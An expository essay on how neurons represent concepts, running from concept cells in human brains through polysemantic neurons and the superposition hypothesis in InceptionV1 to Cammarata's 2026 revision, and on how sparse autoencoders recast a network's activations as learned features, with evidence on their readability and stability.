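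For someone trying to interpret a neuron, how puzzling its combination of responses is matters more than how many things it responds to. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) describe a neuron that responded to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who starred together in *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. Another responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, though all three acted in *Rocky* films. A third responded to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in *Airplane!* Arruda and Quian Quiroga think such neurons reflect associations from the patient's own experience, and they report that a neuron can begin responding to a second item within hours of the patient learning to pair it with the first. If so, an observer who knows nothing about the patient's life may miss how the things a neuron responds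 to are related.

### Recordings from 2025 and 2026

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested whether these neurons respond to a person or to a person in a particular situation. They taught nine patients pairs of stories about the same person or place. In one story, the patient meets Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. Of 33 neurons and clusters that responded to one person or place more than another, 32 responded equally in both stories. A computer using all the recorded activity could identify the person or place 84% of the time, but could not identify which of the two stories was involved (46%, where guessing gives 50%). This favours labels such as "Jackie Chan" over more complicated ones, at least for the few people and places in the experiment.

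Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, describe "feature neurons" that respond to groups of similar-looking faces, whoever they belong to and whether or not they are familiar. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* extends the finding to objects, with recordings from 3,173 neurons. A feature neuron could easily be mistaken for a grandmother cell if an experiment included only one of the faces it responds to.

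Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the face study showed each picture only once and counted activity two standard deviations above the usual level as a response, so many of the responses could be due to chance. The neurons that responded to single people also took 438 milliseconds to do so, which they consider too late for visual perception and more typical of memory. These criticisms are serious, but Cao and colleagues report that a neuron's range predicted its responses to new faces, which chance responses would not do.

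Selective neurons may also carry only part of the information. *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep* describes a model trained on recordings of neurons in ten people who had watched a video. The model detected which characters and other concepts they were recalling. Of the 626 neurons and clusters recorded, 37 responded selectively to a single character. The model was no better at detecting memories of a character when more of these responded to that character, so it was probably getting much of its information from neurons that were not selective for one character.

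### Inferring local codes from damage

Brain damage might show what a brain's knowledge depends on, which recording cannot. Neuropsychologists look for double dissociations, in which one patient does badly at one task and well at another, and a second patient with a different injury shows the reverse. Many have inferred that each injury destroyed a separate component for one of the tasks. LibreTexts describes how Martha Farah challenged this "locality assumption" in 1994. She built a distributed network for each of three cases in which researchers had made this inference. Damaging part of a network produced deficits as selective as the patients'. She concluded that a selective deficit does not prove that a function is local.

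Medler, Dawson and Kingstone replied in 2005 that Farah had assumed her networks were distributed throughout without looking inside them. In their own experiment with the logic network, removing units that were more local caused more specific deficits, so Farah's networks may have had local parts too. They went further and claimed that a model must have "some form of functional localization" to show a double dissociation.

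That claim is justified only if localization includes groups of shared neurons. Suppose Lettvin's surgeon removed all two million neurons that respond to a patient's mother, and that the neurons for different things overlap only by chance. Any other person or thing would lose about 4,000 of its two million neurons, or 0.2%. The patient would forget his mother and hardly anything else, although every neuron the surgeon removed also served dozens of other memories. His memories of things he associates with her would probably be damaged more, since their neurons overlap more with hers. Removing a single neuron would have almost no effect, even if it had responded only to his mother in every test.

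## Cat faces and car fronts: the superposition explanation and its revision

Researchers can test an artificial neuron on as many pictures as they like, which they can't do with a neuron in a human brain. Testing an image network called InceptionV1 this way, they found neurons that responded to seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and car fronts. The usual explanation was that the network had too few neurons to give each thing its own, until one of the researchers who had proposed this changed his mind in 2026.

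### Mixed neurons in InceptionV1

InceptionV1, a neural network from 2014, sorts photographs into categories, many of them dog breeds. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues tried to understand it one neuron and one connection at a time. They found much of it readable. For example, it detects circles by combining neurons for curves, and dog heads by combining neurons for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The researchers called such groups of connected neurons "circuits".

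One neuron in a late layer was harder to explain, because it responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things and monosemantic if it responds to only one. In the last layer, nearly every neuron seemed to be polysemantic.

The researchers also found a circuit that seemed to show how such neurons arise. One layer had a neuron for cars, which took its input from neurons for wheels and windows. In the next layer, the car feature appeared to spread across several neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. Olah and Cammarata interpreted this as a way to save neurons. A car would activate several dog neurons in a combination that no dog produces, and later neurons could detect the car from that combination.

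This would be superposition, as in the dense code for the coloured shapes, because the dog neurons would represent cars without standing for any property that cars and dogs share.

### The superposition hypothesis

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) turned this explanation into a general hypothesis. They suppose that a network represents each feature as a direction, a fixed combination of activations. A layer with 100 neurons has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore represent more features than it has neurons if it tolerated some interference, because when one feature is active, any feature whose direction overlaps with its own looks slightly active too.

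According to the hypothesis, the network is a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. Each real neuron then responds to several features, which may be unrelated. Many other ways of packing the features into neurons would work about equally well, so an observer learns almost nothing about the features from knowing which ones share a neuron.

Finding a polysemantic neuron is not enough to establish superposition. In Shi and colleagues' rotated code, two neurons each respond to two features, but there are no more features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously shown a network representing more features than it had dimensions, and they built a network small enough to settle whether this can happen.

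### Five features in two dimensions

The input to their network is a list of n numbers, x, one for each feature. Each feature is 0 with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature, and that column is the feature's direction. The m numbers in h are the compressed version. Multiplying h by the same table turned on its side, Wᵀ, gives one total for each feature. The network then adds a bias, b, to each total, and the ReLU function replaces any negative result with 0. Training reduces the loss

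L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over all the training inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. A mistake on an important feature therefore costs more.

Without the ReLU, the network learns only the m most important features. It does the same with the ReLU if the features are active most of the time. Elhage and colleagues tried 20 features in five dimensions, each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. As they made the features sparser, the network began to represent more of them than it had dimensions. The less important features overlapped first, initially in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

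Such a pair can share a single dimension, with one feature setting it to 1 and the other to −1. When only one feature is active, the other's output is −1 before the ReLU, which changes it to 0. When both are active, they cancel out and both outputs are 0.

Five equally important features in two dimensions can form a pentagon, with directions of length 1 at intervals of 72 degrees. The overlap between two of these directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for features that are two steps apart. The directions are:

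| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dimension | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Second dimension | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

When feature 1 is active with a value of 1, it gives itself a total of 1, its neighbours 0.31 each and the other two −0.81 each. The ReLU removes the negative totals, and a bias of −0.31 on every feature removes the false signals at the neighbours. These are the outputs for one active feature and for two pairs:

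| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the only error is that the bias lowers its value from 1 to 0.69. The network could correct this by making the directions 20% longer and changing the bias to −0.45. When two neighbouring features are active, each cancels the effect of the bias on the other, and the output is perfect.

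In the bottom row, the network fails to recover either active feature and gives a positive output for one that is absent. Feature 2 lies between the two active features, 1 and 3, and receives 0.31 from each, or 0.62 in total. The bias subtracts 0.31, which leaves a false signal of 0.31. Features 1 and 3 each get 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the bias pushes below zero.

The pentagon meets the many-to-many criterion. Every feature except the first uses both dimensions, and each dimension helps represent at least four features. If an observer knows only that the first dimension is at 0.31, the active feature could be 2, 5, or feature 1 if it is weakly active. The value of the second dimension shows which one it is, provided only one feature is active.

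### Why rare features make the trade worthwhile

The alternative to the pentagon is to give two features a dimension each and ignore the other three. Which is better depends on how often two features are active at once. Suppose all five matter equally, each is either 0 or 1, and each is active with probability p regardless of the others. If the network ignores a feature, the best it can do is always guess its average, p, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). Ignoring three features therefore costs 3p(1 − p). For the pentagon, one can work out the error for every combination of active features and weight it by how often that combination occurs:

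| How often each feature is active | Error with two features kept | Error with the pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.47 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.006 |

When each feature is active half the time, the pentagon has about twice the error of the other arrangement, because several features are usually active and their signals interfere. When each is active 1% of the time, two or more are active together in only about one input in a thousand, and the pentagon has about a fifth of the other arrangement's error. The two arrangements have equal error when each feature is active a little over a quarter of the time.

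Hinton's coarse coding of dots on a surface needs sparse contents for the same reason.

### Features that occur together

These calculations assume that the features are independent, but real features seldom are. A text that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December. In the pentagon, the network reconstructs two active features perfectly if they are neighbours but loses them if they are two steps apart, so placing features that often occur together next to each other would reduce its error.

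Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a network of the same design on real text, using 1.6 million passages from Wikipedia. They represented each passage by which of 10,000 common words it contained, and the network had to compress these 10,000 features into between 200 and 1,000 dimensions. It gave related words similar directions, so the interference between them often helped.

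Suppose, for example, that *December* and *Christmas* always appear together and the network gives both the same direction, each with a weight of 0.71 in a single dimension. When both are present, each word gets 0.5 from itself and 0.5 from the other, for the correct total of 1. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, whereas separate dimensions would need a weight of 1 for each word, making the sum 2. Networks are often trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the shared direction. But if *Christmas* later appears alone, the network gives both words a value of 0.5.

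In the network trained on Wikipedia, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, and seasonal words such as *summer* lined up with the months in which they tend to appear. With 200 dimensions, words also formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. Other researchers had already found such circles and clusters in language models. The original toy model could not explain them, because overlap between features is harmful in that model and the features are pushed apart.

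Prieto and colleagues also trained a small network on twelve artificial features with circular correlations, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network laid the features out in the same circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve, each feature had its own dimension.

These networks still have superposition, because they have more features than dimensions. But the packing is far from arbitrary. If related features have similar directions, an observer can learn something about a feature from the others that share its unit.

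### Cammarata changes his mind

Cammarata announced on October 15, 2026, that large networks may be much easier to understand than people had thought, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026). In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and others had misread the evidence from InceptionV1. He rejects superposition as the explanation for the network's polysemantic neurons. He instead blames its architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak research tools that made the result look more confused than it was.

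He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and stands to gain if networks prove easy to read. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

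Cammarata now reads the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a detailed account in Chinese, explains how he reached this reading. Researchers often study a neuron by having a program adjust a picture until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. InceptionV1 was trained on many pictures of cats and dogs, so these artificial pictures tended to acquire whiskers and fur whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's team made the program stay closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked for pictures that suppress it.

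The neuron responded to the pointed faces of foxes, to flames, to the V-shaped jets of a fireboat and to the fronts of cars. Round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. If the neuron detects V shapes, it resembles the red unit in the colour-and-shape code. When it fires, an observer learns that the picture contains a V shape but not whether the shape belongs to a cat or a car.

A label chosen after the fact can make any unit look local, but "V shape" is better than "cat face or car front" because it gives testable predictions. If it is right, the neuron should ignore a round-faced cat and respond to a V-shaped object that nobody has tried. The fireboat and the suppressed wheels support this label, but a proper test would use pictures chosen by someone who had not seen the neuron's responses.

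The original mistake is understandable because, as a commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a network may use concepts its researchers don't know. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might look at a direction that tracks entropy and see only an odd mixture of situations.

### The car among the dogs

The car circuit was stronger evidence for superposition than the cat-and-car neuron, because it seemed to show the network putting a car feature into unrelated dog neurons. This saves neurons only if something in a later layer recovers the car feature from a combination of the dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination". The car circuit was the only one of its kind that he and Olah published, and he says he knows of no other.

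Cammarata's team traced how signals pass through the circuit and cut connections to see what changed. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons instead respond to anything that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Most such things in the training pictures were dogs, which is why the neurons looked like dog neurons. A car seen from the front activates them too, and the signal then goes on to the later circuits for both cars and dogs. The network represents the car by composition, with one neuron for what it is and others for how it is facing.

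Cutting connections and following the signal was the right way to test the old explanation, since a connection's existence alone is poor evidence. In the pentagon, WᵀW links each feature to its neighbours with a weight of 0.31, which serves no purpose when only one of them is active. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights and regard them as a central problem for explaining a network's behaviour in general and not just on one input. A connection from a car neuron to a dog neuron could be a useless by-product like this, a way of storing the car feature in the dog neuron, or a sensible link between a car and its pose. Only the connection's effects later in the network can distinguish these cases.

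### Retraining the network with more and less room

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements developed since 2014 to help deep layers learn. He kept the network's size and training data the same. When he and his colleagues first studied the original, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer, an estimated 5% at the time. In the improved version, Cammarata finds that 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons are easy to interpret.

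The number of neurons did not change, so a shortage of neurons can't fully explain why the original was so hard to read, though it may be part of the reason. Cammarata says that the original's later layers overflowed, and a better architecture could have relieved the shortage there by letting other layers do more of the computation.

He therefore also trained versions of the network over a 300-fold range of sizes, and found them broadly readable at every size. A large version has separate neurons for many specific kinds of car, while a small one has a single neuron for all of them. If the small network were a noisy imitation of the large one, as the superposition hypothesis supposes, we would expect its neurons to mix particular kinds of car with unrelated things.

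An even tighter bottleneck gave a similar result, according to 高. Cammarata reduced one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. Signals in this architecture cannot bypass that layer, so they all had to pass through the ten neurons. All ten were interpretable. One responded to curves and loops in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others responded to various kinds of circles.

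This test is weaker than it appears, because the toy model predicts superposition only for features that are rarely active. When features are common, the model represents a few and drops the rest. Curves are much more common in photographs than any particular kind of object. Cutting a late layer from hundreds of neurons to ten would test the hypothesis better, because features there are rarer.

The toy model also leaves out the merging of related features, which the small networks seem to have done. Its features are independent, so they have no broader category to merge into. Different kinds of car are alike and need similar treatment, so a network short of room can save a neuron by no longer telling them apart. Prieto and colleagues' result is closer to this, because their network gives neighbouring months similar directions when it has very few dimensions. Their result and Cammarata's both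 suggest that a network short of room groups related things first.

### Recursive generalization

Even when studied with better tools, some neurons still respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata explains most of these by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends during training from what it first detects to something related, then to something related to that. The idea first appeared in a little-noticed part of a 2021 paper he worked on, before he had watched neurons change during training.

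In his example, from a language model, a neuron that detected the letters *iy* grew to detect *diy* and then *do it yourself*, which does not contain *iy*. An observer who saw only *iy* and *do it yourself* would call the neuron polysemantic. Each step makes sense, though, because *diy* contains *iy* and stands for *do it yourself*.

高 gives a longer example with pictures. A neuron might begin by detecting fields of yellow rapeseed flowers. Its response could spread by colour to other yellow things, by shape to round things, and by association to dogs that run through such fields, and it might end up responding to broccoli.

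Cammarata also retrained the original architecture, which still produces confusing deep layers, and tracked the least readable neurons he could find as they developed. He reports that even these neurons came to respond to related things for reasons he could understand. If he is right, the combination of things that share a neuron is informative even in the network that inspired the superposition hypothesis.

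Recursive generalization and superposition predict different patterns in how a neuron gains new responses during training. Each new response should be close to an existing one if the network generalizes step by step, but need not be if the network packs things together arbitrarily. Researchers can check this by saving copies of a network during training. They would need to define "close" beforehand, because with enough steps one can find a plausible path between almost any two things. For a fair comparison, they could test whether a neuron's responses have shorter paths between them than responses taken at random from different neurons.

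A neuron is still ambiguous to someone trying to read the network, even when its history makes sense. If the *iy* neuron fires, the text may contain *iy* or *do it yourself*, and the observer has to check other neurons or the text itself to find out which. The human neuron that responded to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow is ambiguous in the same way.

### What each side has shown about trained networks

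The toy model proves that ordinary training can produce superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves, so there is no doubt about what the network represents. They also showed that a small network can compute absolute values on features in superposition. But they gave the network sparse, independent features and trained it to reconstruct every one. Nobody has such a list of features for InceptionV1, which was trained only to name what is in a photograph. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

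Other evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 comes from *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. Sparse autoencoders describe a layer's activations with a new and larger set of units. The new units included curve detectors for angles that no single neuron covered, and they split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. This suggests that some features in these layers are spread over several neurons. However, Cammarata suspects that such methods create much of the structure they find. Finding these units also does not show that later layers use them.

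Cammarata has shown that nearly every neuron in the last layer of an improved InceptionV1 is easy to describe. This doesn't rule out superposition, because a neuron that is easy to describe can still help represent other things. In the pentagon, for example, the first dimension has its largest positive value for feature 1, so an observer who looked only at the strongest responses would label it "feature 1" and consider it readable. That label would miss the weaker values of 0.31 that help represent features 2 and 5. In discussing language models, Cammarata acknowledges that how many features a neuron seems to represent depends a good deal on how far one looks into its weak activations.

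Researchers could try to settle the matter by looking for the missing detail in his small networks. If a small network represents cars only with its single car neuron, no combination of neurons should distinguish the kinds of car that have their own neurons in the large version. If some combination does, and interfering with it changes the network's answers, then the small network is using features that can't be read from its neurons one at a time. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

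The same summary includes three critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes much for interpretability as a whole. Hilton's objection is about how much of a network anyone has explained, and a network could still be mostly unexplained even if all its neurons were readable.

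The case against superposition as the cause of InceptionV1's confusing neurons is fairly strong, since the same number of neurons can be readable and the best-known circuit seems to have another explanation, but it is much weaker for networks in general. Cammarata reports similar findings for language models, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes them in more detail, but language models can also represent features outside their neurons.

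In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream, the shared set of activations that every layer reads from and adds to. She doesn't expect it in the neurons, because interference everywhere would create too much noise. The toy model's compressed layer, h, is more like the residual stream than a layer of neurons. It has no ReLU of its own, so its individual dimensions aren't special, and the pentagon would work equally well at any angle.

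## Sparse autoencoders: choosing new units to make the relation local

An observer can describe a network's activations using units other than its neurons. In the mixed code for the coloured shapes, combinations such as A + B − C each pick out one colour, although no single unit does. Treating each combination as a unit makes the relation to the colours one-to-one without changing the network. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained to find such combinations when nobody knows the contents in advance. Its units are usually called features too, but "learned features" is safer because researchers disagree about whether the original network uses them.

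Changing the units can make a representation much easier to read. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) recounts a 2012 experiment by Murphy and colleagues on word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words by the contexts they occur in. The experiment compared a standard way of compressing the word statistics with one in which few numbers are active for any word. In a test of how interpretable people found the results, precision was 46% for the standard version and 92% for the sparse one. The two versions predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, so the sparse one was easier to read without being noticeably more informative.

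### Encoding, decoding and the penalty

Let x be the activations of a layer for one token, which is a word or part of a word. The autoencoder usually has many more units than the layer has neurons. Its first half, the encoder, calculates an activation for each unit i:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

The encoder subtracts a baseline b from the layer's activations, multiplies the results by the unit's weights eᵢ, adds them up and adds a bias cᵢ. The ReLU changes any negative total to 0. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations. Each unit has a direction dᵢ of length 1, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the units' activations:

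x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all the weights and biases to reduce the loss

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

averaged over a very large number of tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, and λ sets its strength. Another common design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active units.

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows why the penalty is needed. Suppose feature 2 is active, so that x = (0.31, 0.95), and the baseline is zero. Two units that point along the original dimensions can rebuild x exactly with activations of 0.31 and 0.95, which sum to 1.26. A single unit that points in the direction of feature 2 can do it with an activation of 1. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.126 with the two units and 0.1 with the single unit, so training favours the unit that stands for the feature. The encoder can give this unit an activation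 of 1 and the other four units zero if each unit's weights are 1.45 times its direction and its bias is −0.45.

The penalty tends to make the activations of learned features too low, since lowering the activation from 1 to 0.95 reduces the loss slightly further, to 0.0975. The method also depends on the contents being sparse. If features 1 and 3 are both active, x is (0.19, 0.59), which is exactly 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. The loss is 0.2 with the two correct units but only 0.062 with the one wrong unit. The autoencoder would therefore represent x with feature 2, which is absent, instead of features 1 and 3.

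### 512 neurons redescribed as 4,096 features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. Many of the neurons were hard to interpret; one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 units on the layer's activations for 8 billion tokens, and studied one with 4,096 units most closely. They set aside 460 of the units in that autoencoder because those units were never or almost never active.

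One learned feature responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. Their share is 25% at the weakest activations and 98% above an activation of 5. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way. The feature's direction has weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracks the feature best responds to a mixture of languages other than English.

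To compare learned features with neurons in general, one of the researchers rated both without knowing which was which. He scored 412 ranges of activation, weak as well as strong, from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not guess what a neuron represented. The difference is large, but it rests on the judgement of one person who had helped develop the method.

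A test using the language model Claude relied less on personal judgment. Claude wrote an explanation of each unit from examples, and a model then used the explanation to pick out which tokens the unit makes more likely to come next. The model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%. Claude had not used these effects to write the explanations, so the labels were not merely fitted after the fact.

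Even in this successful case, the relation is not quite one-to-one. The Arabic feature does not activate on the prefix *al-*, the Arabic definite article, but a different feature does. At least four features respond to Arabic or related scripts. One of the larger autoencoders has over a hundred features that mainly respond to the word *the*, each in a different context. Each unit can still have one content if the contents are as narrow as "*the* in mathematical text". But then the list of contents depends partly on the size of the autoencoder, just as the supposed grandmother cells for toast depended on how finely one divides toast into classes.

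The learned features also leave out part of the network. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. The largest autoencoder raised this to 94.5%.

In 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with autoencoders of about 1, 4 and 34 million units. On average, fewer than 300 units were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Many features were abstract, and some responded to the same thing in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the units were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

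### Readable features in networks that have learned nothing

A learned feature could be easy to interpret because of patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned. Bricken and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model and training a new autoencoder on its activations. Many of the new features responded to a single token, such as *file* or *nature*, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure.

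In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the check on larger models. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. They had a language model write explanations of 100 features from each autoencoder. They then gave it passages with certain tokens marked and asked it to judge, from a feature's explanation, whether those tokens were the ones that activate the feature.

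The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially for larger models. They fell almost to chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token received a fresh random input, so the inputs did not consistently distinguish one word from another. In a network with random weights, *file* still enters in the same form every time, so an autoencoder can recover that form and produce a feature that is easy to label correctly.

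In the trained models, however, features from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract contents, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The result shows that features can have a high average readability score even when the network has learned nothing, so readability cannot be the evidence that a feature reflects something the network has learned. Given the difference in later layers, it doesn't show that the features of trained models are artefacts.

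### Larger comparisons with the original units

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used texts that people had already sorted into categories, such as news topics or parts of speech, instead of written explanations. For each category, they found the 80 units with the highest average activation. All four parts of speech shared about 38% of these units in the language model Gemma-2-2B, and about 18% in an autoencoder with about 16,000 units. Gemma's units here are the separate dimensions of a layer's output, whereas Bricken and colleagues studied the neurons inside the layer.

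A unit can be active for several categories and still separate them, if it is weakly active for one and strongly active for another. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also measured how much a unit's activations for different categories overlap. A score of 0 means that they are distributed identically, and 1 means that they don't overlap at all:

| Categories | Original units | 16,000 learned features | 65,000 learned features |
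|---|---|---|---|
| 4 parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 4 news topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 6 emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 7 types of name | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 14 encyclopedia topics | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The scoring rules probably favour the autoencoders somewhat. A unit gets a perfect score of 1 if all its activations come from one category, which can easily happen by chance when the unit is rarely active.

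The same study tried to remove one category from the model while leaving the others intact. If each category had its own units, turning those units off should be enough. But turning off the most active units worked better with learned features than with original units in only 19 of 40 comparisons on Gemma. For parts of speech, this method reduced accuracy on the other categories as much as on the target. A gentler method, which weakens an activation according to how typical it is of the target category, worked better with learned features in 38 of the 40. The autoencoder had made the categories easier to separate, but an observer still had to look at how active each unit was, and at many units together. Categories as broad as "noun" may be too coarse for these features, much as the unit for *red* does not stand for any one object.

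In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) collected 16,835 responses from 481 participants. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activate a unit and nine that do not, then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the first group. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the first experiment, on the image network ResNet50, participants were right 83.5% of the time for learned features and 78.8% for neurons.

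Colin and colleagues noticed that people could sometimes succeed just by seeing that one group contained monkeys and the other did not. When they matched the subjects of the two groups more closely, the gap widened, with figures of 85.1% and 76.2%. In a second network, VGG16, the figures were 81.5% and 77.1%.

These gaps are much smaller than the one between 12 and 0 in the 2023 ratings. One likely reason is that participants saw only pictures that strongly activate a unit, and neurons look most consistent on those pictures. The learned features also came from a different method, non-negative matrix factorization, which describes activations as sums of non-negative parts. The researchers applied it separately to the 300 pictures that most activated each neuron and extracted only ten features each time. The experiment supports changing the units, but it doesn't test sparse autoencoders or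 a full set of features for a layer.

Some of the benefit may not require more units than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found neurons a worse basis than principal components for AlexNet, an older image network. Principal components are perpendicular directions, so there can't be more of them than neurons. Such a network can be hard to read in one basis and easier in another without any superposition, like the rotated code with two features.

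### Two runs, two sets of features

If an autoencoder discovers the units of a network, training it twice should give the same units. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each feature in one run with one in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted two features as shared if both their encoder weights and their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

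Autoencoders with about 32,000 units, trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features between runs. With 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, they shared 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one run's features appeared in no other run. Some of these features were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but the most similar feature in the other run was nearly unrelated.

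Both runs describe the same network, so the network cannot explain the difference between them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of learned features is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and should not be treated as a complete list of what the network uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders of 16,384 units on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. This figure is more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, but it comes from a different model and a looser test that compares only decoder directions.

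The stable features contribute more to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often, and removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things such as word fragments, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

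Taken together, the unstable features of one run covered much the same region of the activations as those of another, so they were not random, but each run divided the region up differently. The researchers showed how this can happen with an artificial example of 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run and matched the real features, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane about equally well. Features that form a circle, like the months in the network trained on Wikipedia, might have the same problem. One run could have a unit for January and another a unit for the weeks around New Year.

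Stability also depends on the design of the autoencoder. With the penalty described above instead of TopK, 81% of the features on the GPT-2 layer were stable and fewer than 1% unstable, but the reconstructions were less accurate. Stability distinguishes a trained network from a random one more reliably than readability does. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared, but the explanations could still score well.

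### Do the new units belong to the network?

Cammarata suspected that such methods create much of what they find. Defenders can reply that the autoencoder, unlike a probe for "red", gets no labels, so the grouping has to come from the activations. But activations reflect the text as well as the network, and the penalty favours some groupings over others. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

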